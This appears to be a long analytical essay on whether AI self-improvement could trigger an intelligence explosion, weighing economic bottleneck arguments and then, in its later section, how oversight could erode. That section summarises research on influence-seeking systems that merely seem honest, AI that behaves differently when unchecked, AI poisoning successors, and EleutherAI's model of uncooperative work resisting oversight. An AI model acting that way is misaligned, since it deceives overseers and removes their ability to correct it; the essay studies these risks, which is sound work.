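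This also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Competitors' results differ more when success depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones, and rivals copy whatever they can find out about. Hanson points out that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributes the more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

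Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. An AI that improves AI is improving the inventor itself, whereas a computer mouse doesn't make its inventor any cleverer. Hanson didn't see why AI would have a greater cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

The evidence mostly favours Hanson on the size of the steps. According to AI Impacts' summary, he draws on other fields to argue that most innovation consists of many little things, and that citation counts show no academic field where progress comes in big lumps. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has likewise attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. The transformer, the simple design both models depend on, is an obvious counterexample. Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away,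 which now looks far too long.

But progress through small steps can still be fast. A company running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in its own data centres would have something like the community that Engelbart lacked, and could keep what it learned to itself. And if companies do copy one another's improvements, the whole field can speed up together. Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that a small team will leave the rest of the world behind, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress overall.

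Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) also objects that a sudden explosion requires a lot to happen at once. An AI has to find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and that works on a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. It also has to become an agent with its own goals, which then have to change radically along the way. This is a fair description of the scenario Hanson was attacking, but it doesn't fit Eth and Davidson's argument nearly as well. Their argument requires AI to do very large amounts of ordinary research, but it doesn't require any single breakthrough, and the AI's goals affect how dangerous the result is more than how fast it comes.

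### Chips, factories and money

If the software loop is too weak to accelerate, AI progress might still accelerate through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two slower loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Better chips then allow better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

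The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. The last column is the factor by which each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | 1 trillion |
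| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and printing the chips: many months | 65% | 1 million |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000, using energy captured on Earth |

The delays come from physical work. A company can fine-tune an existing model quickly, but a better chip design doesn't help until manufacturers have adapted their factories and made enough of the new chips to matter. Making more chips of any design eventually requires building more factories. Forethought acknowledges that these delays might shrink as AI improves manufacturing.

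The software loop will probably also start first, because AI companies can collect all the data they need by observing their own work. Chip research is harder to automate because it relies on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass on to apprentices, and because its experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

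Forethought estimates that the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, growth is exponential, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower for intellectual work alone, and would fall further near physical limits, but Forethought still expects it to be above one. Chip research hasn't led to runaway growth so far because people do most of it, and better chips don't increase the number of human researchers.

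Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These estimates apply only once AI has taken over the relevant work, which for the 90 per cent figure includes every job involved in making chips, a very demanding condition. Both estimates also exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, which is close to the gradual view, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak to accelerate progress. Growth through all three loops starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because of the long delays, then speeds up and eventually becomes extremely fast, since there is so much room to grow. In a bumpier scenario, a software explosion multiplies effective compute by about a thousand and then slows down, and growth through hardware takes over later. Any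 takeoff that needs hardware is likely to involve more countries, including chip-making ones such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

Money connects the hardware loops to AI capability. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly already happening at individual companies. One company can turn revenue into compute fairly quickly, because it can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and its purchases don't raise prices much. If every company tries this at once, they have to wait for new factories. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the larger economic loops to be slow, and leave them out of their main estimates.

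Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to combine software, hardware and spending in one set of equations. Astral Codex Ten reported that it forecast a takeoff lasting roughly four years. That is between the fast and gradual views, and about as long as one doubling of the economy in Christiano's slow takeoff. The model is now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson built it before anyone could measure what AI agents contribute to AI research.

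### Loops that accelerate only together

Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can accelerate if they strengthen each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for this. In their model, research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere.

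As an invented example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 per cent, and that the same is true of chips and chip research. Because 0.7 is less than 1, each loop on its own would slow down. Now suppose that each improvement also speeds up research in the other sector by 0.4 per cent. When software and chips both improve by 1 per cent, research in both speeds up by 1.1 per cent. The speed of improvement now rises faster than the technology, so growth accelerates.

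Real sectors won't be so evenly matched. But some mix of improvements, perhaps a large one in software and a small one in chips, will speed up research in each sector by the same multiple of that sector's own improvement. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue. If it is above 1, growth accelerates, even if each feedback loop would die out on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI as a sum of three channels. The software channel is the research loop. In the training channel, better AI raises revenue, which funds training compute and data. In the research-compute channel, revenue funds compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1.

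To see how the sum works, take these invented elasticities:

- A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and also speeds up further discoveries directly by 0.2 per cent.
- A 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent and raises revenue by 0.4 per cent.
- An extra 1 per cent of training compute and data raises capability by 0.75 per cent.
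- An extra 1 per cent of research compute speeds up research by 0.5 per cent.

| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software | (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Training compute and data | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Research compute | (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

The divisor of 0.8 is 1 minus the 0.2 from the direct path, and it allows for the help that each discovery gives to later ones. No channel comes close to 1 alone, but together they pass it. (The total isn't the eigenvalue, which is about 1.07 with these numbers, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

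The 0.6 for software is close to a real estimate. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the software loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough figure for recent years is 9 per cent, or 0.6 of what is needed. If that is right, the economic channels would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody yet knows whether they do, because that depends on five more elasticities, including how much AI capability raises output and how much extra data raises capability. Adding the contributions together also assumes that stocks of compute and data build up in proportion to output.

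A total of 1.1 is barely above the threshold, so growth wouldn't look dramatic at first, and two of the three channels may require building factories first. This is roughly what the gradual view predicts.

The economic channels could also be very weak. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might become very good at optimising code, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without getting much better at most other jobs. Progress in AI research would then raise revenue only a little. If it didn't raise revenue at all, only the software channel would be left in the sum, and 0.6 would not be enough.

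Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Growth reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was automated. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it cannot show how likely that is. It is also not independent support for the three-channel sum, since Cunningham and colleagues built on the same theory and Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.

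They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a hypothetical research project where people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast as before. Halving the human share to a twentieth doubles the limit to twenty times, so growth can keep accelerating as long as the share keeps halving. If automation stalls with a tenth of the work left, the limit stays at ten.

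## The case that bottlenecks will keep the loop weak

Sceptics expect automation to stall because AI cannot speed up some of the work. The 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. AI can supply enormous amounts of research labour, but the extra labour will achieve little if the other things research needs stay scarce.

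Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs that might run short. Companies may still need people if AI lacks the taste to choose good research directions. They also need data, and compute to train models, run AI researchers and test ideas. Testing ideas takes the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

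### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if each is worth little without the other, as with taxis and drivers. A firm with ten taxis gains a lot from its tenth driver and almost nothing from its hundredth.

Suppose that research effort is the harmonic mean of labour (L) and experimental compute (E):

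research effort = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

If labour and compute both start at 1, research effort is also 1. If compute stays fixed and labour doubles, effort rises to 1.33. If labour grows a hundredfold, effort rises to 1.98. It can never pass 2, because extra labour shrinks 1/L towards zero but leaves 1/E at 1. The table compares this with two other ways of combining the inputs.

| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Ordinary average (perfect substitutes) | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
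|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

In Forethought's simulation, a fully automated company has 900 times as much labour as before. Ignoring crowding, that multiplies research effort by 30 with the geometric mean, which the simulation uses, but by only 2 with the harmonic mean.

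Under the harmonic mean, the feedback loop also weakens as it runs. With the geometric mean, 1 per cent more labour always adds half a per cent to research effort. With the harmonic mean, it adds half a per cent at first, but only about 0.09 per cent once labour has grown tenfold. At Forethought's median values, the growth exponent p starts at 1.05. With the harmonic mean, p would fall below 1 once labour had grown by 40 per cent.

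The same arithmetic lies behind the tenfold limit on a project where people still do a tenth of the work. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work tenfold, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If it speeds up the same tasks a hundredfold, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, which is close to the limit of 10. The harmonic mean above is the case where s is a half.

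One reply is that these limits may bind only after very large gains. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. Any value below 1 caps the gain from adding labour alone. If labour and compute start out equally important, the cap is twofold at an elasticity of 0.5, 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. So a sceptic has to show that the inputs are strong complements, and the past data on this, which a later section examines, are inconclusive. Even the tenfold limit in the task example is higher than the speed-up in software progress needed to fit three years of AI progress into one, which is only about sixfold on Forethought's assumptions.

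Experiments may also come to need less compute. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that size, then E grows along with L, and so does their harmonic mean. But if researchers must test each idea at close to the size of the largest current models, better algorithms don't allow more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unsettled which of these is true. AI could also choose better experiments, which is the research-taste argument in the AI Futures Model.

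Training compute could limit progress even if compute for experiments does not. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either the quality of algorithms (A) or T, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises. Real algorithmic improvements have also helped large training runs more than small ones. This may be because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would use it. Developers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that help without more compute, but nobody knows how many they would find.

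Only so much research can usefully run at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that this limit has rarely been the main obstacle, because methods of dividing up work have improved about as fast as the supply of people and money has grown. If AI increases that supply much faster, coordination could become the bottleneck. Teams of AI agents that work together on one project are an early attempt to deal with this.

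### Weak links

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In their model, the economy's tasks are complements. As machines improve at some tasks, those tasks become cheap and take up a shrinking share of spending, and the tasks that are hard to improve come to limit growth. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's day, so concerts have become expensive relative to manufactured goods.

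Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the case for a software explosion, calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Although the computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth can accelerate greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

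Amdahl's law shows how severe bottlenecks can be. If software makes up 2 per cent of the economy, and software and other inputs substitute for each other no more easily than in a harmonic mean, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent.

Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise US growth, which has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, is cautious about the timing, as its title indicates, but accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Jones also warns that weak links could bring the dangers of AI forward. Because breaking one link can break a chain, someone could do great damage with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, for instance by hacking the financial system or a virology lab.

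*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how automation has contributed to American growth. It finds that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, so much of the benefit arrives in the years after a task is automated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that the resulting forecast puts output 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

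Growth forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about automation. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner than even that scenario assumes. The two forecasts therefore differ largely over how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and the history of earlier machines is a doubtful guide to that. The transistor example has the same weakness, because in it machines do part of the work and people choose the matrix, whereas AI companies are trying to build systems that do both.

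The argument also applies less directly to AI research than to the economy. A shortage of nurses or electricians can hold back national output without slowing a training run. Research has its own weak links, such as experiments and judgement, but far fewer of them.

### Growth spurts

To model a growth spurt, Cunningham and colleagues take two necessary parts of training whose compute costs add up, so that

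1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂. As that process gets cheaper, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other one.

As an invented example, suppose that the process AI can improve starts out using 90 per cent of the compute. A 1 per cent gain in its efficiency makes further gains 0.2 per cent faster directly. A 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency makes them 1.2 per cent faster, because more capable AI does the research. If s is the improvable process's current share of the compute cost, overall efficiency accelerates when

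0.2 + 1.2s − (1 − s) > 1

The subtracted term is there because each further gain has a smaller effect on the total. When s is 0.9, the left-hand side is 1.18, so progress accelerates. Once AI has made the process twice as efficient, the process's share of the cost is 82 per cent and the left-hand side has fallen to 1. Once the process is nine times as efficient, its share is only half and the left-hand side is 0.3. Overall efficiency has by then risen fivefold and can only double again. To a company in the early stage, progress would look the same as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion.

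Some parts of training also leave little room for improvement. If the kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips, already use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. AI-led gains in optimisation may run out quickly once the easiest improvements have been made.

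One spurt could follow another, since AI might learn to improve the other process as well. So a company's recent acceleration, even if well measured, is weak evidence about how long the acceleration will last.

### Skills that are easy to check

Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Much of mathematics and programming fits this description, and finding a cheaper way to train a model often does too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, and in their analysis only the narrow ones affect whether the research loop accelerates.

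Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to them. Those gains could carry over less if, for example, skill at other jobs depends on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI solving old mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields remains slow.

The same problem could weaken the loop itself. Research includes choosing questions and recognising a promising surprise, and no automatic test can grade those. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to measure agents' ability to do this work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central question of a strong unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the result. In two trials, the agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected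 both results. Two trials are very few, but the method avoids the usual problem of answers already being online.

Narrow progress might still help with the messy jobs. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. This is plausible and would undo much of the sceptical argument, but nobody knows how likely a narrow system is to find such an algorithm.

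### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", by which they mean that its effects will pass through the same slow stages as those of electricity. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations then rebuild themselves around the products, which takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important, and compare it to the industrial revolution.

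In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan compares AI to electricity in factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, so they could lay out the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan thinks this kind of reorganisation has hardly begun for AI, even in software companies.

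Software development also shows why better AI may speed up a job less than expected. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.5 times as fast. Unreliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks is useful for those tasks, but one that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time needs constant supervision.

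Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously and thinks companies can achieve it in the lab. But the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a model generates many small changes to the training process, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to improve speed and efficiency most, which are easy to measure. He expects creativity to lag, but presents his reasons as hypotheses that still need testing.

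Self-improvement would not automatically produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. A cure for a disease needs clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the exact weather a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan believes many tasks have limits of this kind and people are already close to them. Where people are not close, he thinks a lack of learning and tools holds them back more than biology does, and AI is one of the tools they can use.

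His position on self-improvement seems to have shifted a little. In 2025, O'Reilly quoted him as saying that he and Kapoor did not expect self-improvement to be an exception to the slow pattern. In the keynote, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as one possible cause. The following month, in a post on AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor wrote that even if agents acquire the creativity and judgement they now lack, other bottlenecks may slow AI progress. These could include compute, data from real-world experiments, and constraints nobody has noticed because they don't yet limit progress.

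The framework is strongest on the economy. It predicts what Davidson calls a slow impact takeoff, which is compatible with a fast capabilities takeoff inside one company. In the debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes Narayanan's view that self-driving cars and similar products must fail in real conditions before they can learn, which takes time and people willing to be test subjects. But an AI that designs training methods can fail thousands of times on its company's own computers. Its main limit is compute, so the argument again depends on how well labour can replace compute.

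### Whether anyone has seen an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues more bluntly that sixty years after Good proposed the idea, there was no empirical support for an intelligence explosion. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had designed every major new architecture, and performance had improved smoothly as companies spent more. El Louadi also points to falling returns. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

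The MMLU figures prove very little, because scores are capped at 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Smooth curves are also weak evidence, because a loop just above the threshold looks almost exactly like exponential growth at first, and people still did most of the research in the years the curves cover.

Several of the details also look dated after 2026. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. AI agents, working for a combined 800 hours, came close to solving the problem, although people had chosen it. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing algorithms had seemed relatively safe from automation until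 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports two objections: Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and its spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Well-specified tasks are also the kind that a narrow acceleration would reach first. And because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, the finding cannot show that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

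El Louadi was right that nobody had observed a self-sustaining explosion, and nobody has since, but it is no longer true that AI contributes nothing original to its own development. The better sceptical argument now is that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though a rough figure from Cunningham and colleagues the same month implies only about 1.7 times. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and stresses that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

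## The case that capability gains weaken oversight

Even if the research loop is too weak to sustain itself, AI will do a growing share of the work of building AI. Those most worried about the oversight loop point out that researchers who hand over this work get less practice at it and see less of it.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In an invented example, a team makes 100 changes a week to its training code and reviewers read them all. AI then raises output to 1,000 changes a week, and better tools let the reviewers read 300. Oversight has tripled, but the gap has grown from zero to 700 unread changes a week.

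### Losing practice and sight of the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces anything beyond expert understanding. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. He wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

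There is some experimental evidence for the loss of skill. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. This suggests that beginners learn less when AI helps them, which matters because every company eventually needs new experts. It doesn't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have.

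Expectations could make the shortage worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that if people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. With fewer skilled people, handing the work to AI becomes more necessary, which confirms the expectation. This reinforcing loop can start before AI is good enough to do the job.

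Mistakes in AI research can also outlive the system that made them. If busy reviewers miss a plausible-looking flaw in a training method, the company may use the method to train its next model, and may later have to retrain that model to remove the flaw. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also warn of a deliberate version, in which AI with unwanted goals "poisons" the development of its successors.

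### Trust and reliance

People rely on AI when they act on its work without checking it. They can do this without good evidence that the work is sound, and so without good reason to trust it. Airline passengers rely on engines they don't understand, but inspections and long safety records give them good reason to. A reviewer who approves AI-written code because there is no time to read it relies on the AI just as heavily but has no such evidence.

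Bodkin and colleagues think approval is meaningless when the people giving it don't understand what they are approving. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't do so as a group, work on it would stop until they can. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully understands that.

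However, people may have grounds to trust work they don't understand. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating work from evaluating the process that produced it. An editor who can't follow every step of a proof may still trust it because the mathematician who wrote it has a good record. People could test an AI thoroughly on questions they can check, then trust it on some that they can't. This works only if the AI behaves the same way in both cases, and an AI that knew when people could check its work might not. So people could keep relying more on AI while having less evidence to justify it.

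### Earlier versions of the argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways that people could gradually lose control. The first arises because machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and one way to reduce reports is to discourage people from making them. People would notice such problems at first and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, AI would take over the job of choosing better measures, and would learn it by trial and error against some other easy measure.

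In Christiano's second story, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and these score well because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain it. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, they also reward systems that are good at seeming honest. Christiano compares efforts to suppress this behaviour to an immune system. These efforts work while the overseers, whether people or machines, understand more than the systems they watch. Once AI becomes more sophisticated than people, oversight must rely on AI that is subject to the same pressures.

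Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it "very plausible" that this would happen by default. He thought fast progress would make both problems worse, but he was worried even if the transition took several years. If the transition were fast enough, the same failures could happen inside one AI company before the systems spread through the economy.

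Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to society as a whole. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Voters and consumers also steer these systems deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work matters more than people realize, because it has never been absent. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous or listen to them.

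People could gradually lose influence without any AI seeking power and without a sudden jump in capability. They might even grow richer for a while as they made a smaller share of economic decisions. The loss could also spread from the economy to politics, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics, and favourable laws would then raise their profits further.

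The argument is persuasive about incentives but less so about how completely they determine the outcome. Pensioners, for example, have considerable political influence without working, because they vote. But they vote in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if that dependence ended. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If bottlenecks stopped that progress while many jobs still needed people, much of the dependence on human work would remain.

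Carlsmith compares two feedback loops. In the first, AI labour makes AI more capable. In the second, which Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety", AI labour improves people's ability to make AI safe. Carlsmith is most afraid of scenarios where the first loop speeds up while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. If people needed a year to make each generation of AI safe and a new generation arrived every two months, they would fall further behind with each one. The remedies are to slow the first loop or speed up the second, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could hold back AI development for long.

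### EleutherAI's two pools

EleutherAI modelled this contest mathematically. The model divides the AI labour used to build future AI into two pools, cooperative work and uncooperative work that resists oversight. It sorts work by task rather than by system, so an AI system that misbehaves on one task in twenty contributes 5 per cent of its work to the uncooperative pool. Human labour forms a third pool, which stays the same size while AI labour grows.

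Each pool reproduces itself, because new training methods and tools inherit a lot from old ones. The relative self-propagation rate compares how well the two pools do this, with 1 meaning equally well. Leakage adds to the uncooperative pool when people or cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative AI. Leakage runs only in this direction because EleutherAI thinks neglect can easily make AI less cooperative but is unlikely to make it more cooperative.

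Correction involves three stocks of problems: unseen, documented but not repaired, and repaired. People and cooperative AI add to the documented stock by monitoring, and move problems out of it by repairing them. Unseen problems build up because AI operations go wrong in new ways as they grow and become more complex, and because uncooperative AI works against monitoring. Only repairs reduce the pool of uncooperative AI, so finding a problem doesn't help until someone fixes it.

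Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c the cooperative share (1 − u), and h the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Leakage is k, relative self-propagation is s, and O is the repaired share, meaning the fraction of uncooperative work that repairs stop. Some repairs redirect the work into the cooperative pool, as when developers retrain a model. Others, such as a filter that blocks an answer, destroy it, and d is the fraction destroyed. If both people and AI leak at the rate k, the equations are

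G = k(c + h) + su

F = c + h + su − dOG

u′ = 1.75 × [(1 − O)G/F − u]

G is the uncooperative work that would appear without repairs, and F is all new work. In the last line, u moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new work, and the factor of 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. The derivative u′ is the change in u per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month, where one unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7.

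The three stocks are b (documented), r (repaired) and x (unseen), each counted per unit of AI labour:

b′ = m(c + h)/F − ρb − b

r′ = ρb − r

x′ = n + amu/F − x

O = r/(b + r + x)

Here m is the productivity of monitoring, ρ (rho) is the repair rate, and n is the amount of new, unseen trouble that each unit of AI growth brings. The number a measures how effective uncooperative work is at hiding problems relative to how effective cooperative work is at finding them. The last term in each of the first three lines accounts for growth in AI labour, which spreads the existing stock more thinly. These lines assume that people and AI are equally good at monitoring, as EleutherAI does in its central estimate.

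### A simplified steady state

A simplification shows how the pieces interact. Leave out human labour, let both pools propagate equally well (s = 1), redirect all repaired work into the cooperative pool (d = 0), and hold O constant. The uncooperative fraction of new work is then (1 − O)[k(1 − u) + u]. The share stops changing when this equals u, which gives

u = k(1 − O) / (O + k(1 − O))

Suppose leakage is 5 per cent. The uncooperative share of work settles at 7 per cent if repairs stop 40 per cent of uncooperative work, but at 49 per cent if they stop only 5 per cent. A little accidental leakage can lead to a large uncooperative share because uncooperative work that escapes repair produces more uncooperative work.

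O is unlikely to stay constant, because uncooperative AI contributes nothing to repairs. Suppose O is proportional to the cooperative share, so that O = O₀(1 − u), where O₀ is the value of O when all AI is cooperative. If O₀ is greater than k, the steady state is k(1 − O₀) / (O₀(1 − k)).

| Repaired share when all AI is cooperative | Uncooperative share if O stays constant | Uncooperative share if O falls as u rises |
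|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 8% |
| 20% | 17% | 21% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 5% | 49% | 100% |

The feedback hardly matters when repairs are strong but does great damage when they are weak. Once O₀ is no higher than the leakage rate, uncooperative work displaces cooperative work entirely.

### The full model's results

EleutherAI had to choose a value for every input. These are its central estimates:

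| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour compared with AI labour (h) | 5 | AI speeds up development by about 20% |
| Uncooperative share today (u) | 5% | Companies' checks find about 2.5%, and EleutherAI assumes they catch half |
| Leakage (k) | 6.2% | Worked backwards from today's uncooperative share |
| Relative self-propagation (s) | 1 | No firm evidence either way |
| Hiding compared with finding problems (a) | 2 | A loose judgement |
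| Repair rate (ρ) | 1.27 | AI labour doubles in 5 months, and known problems halve in about 4 |
| Fraction of repaired work destroyed (d) | 0.7 | A rule of thumb |

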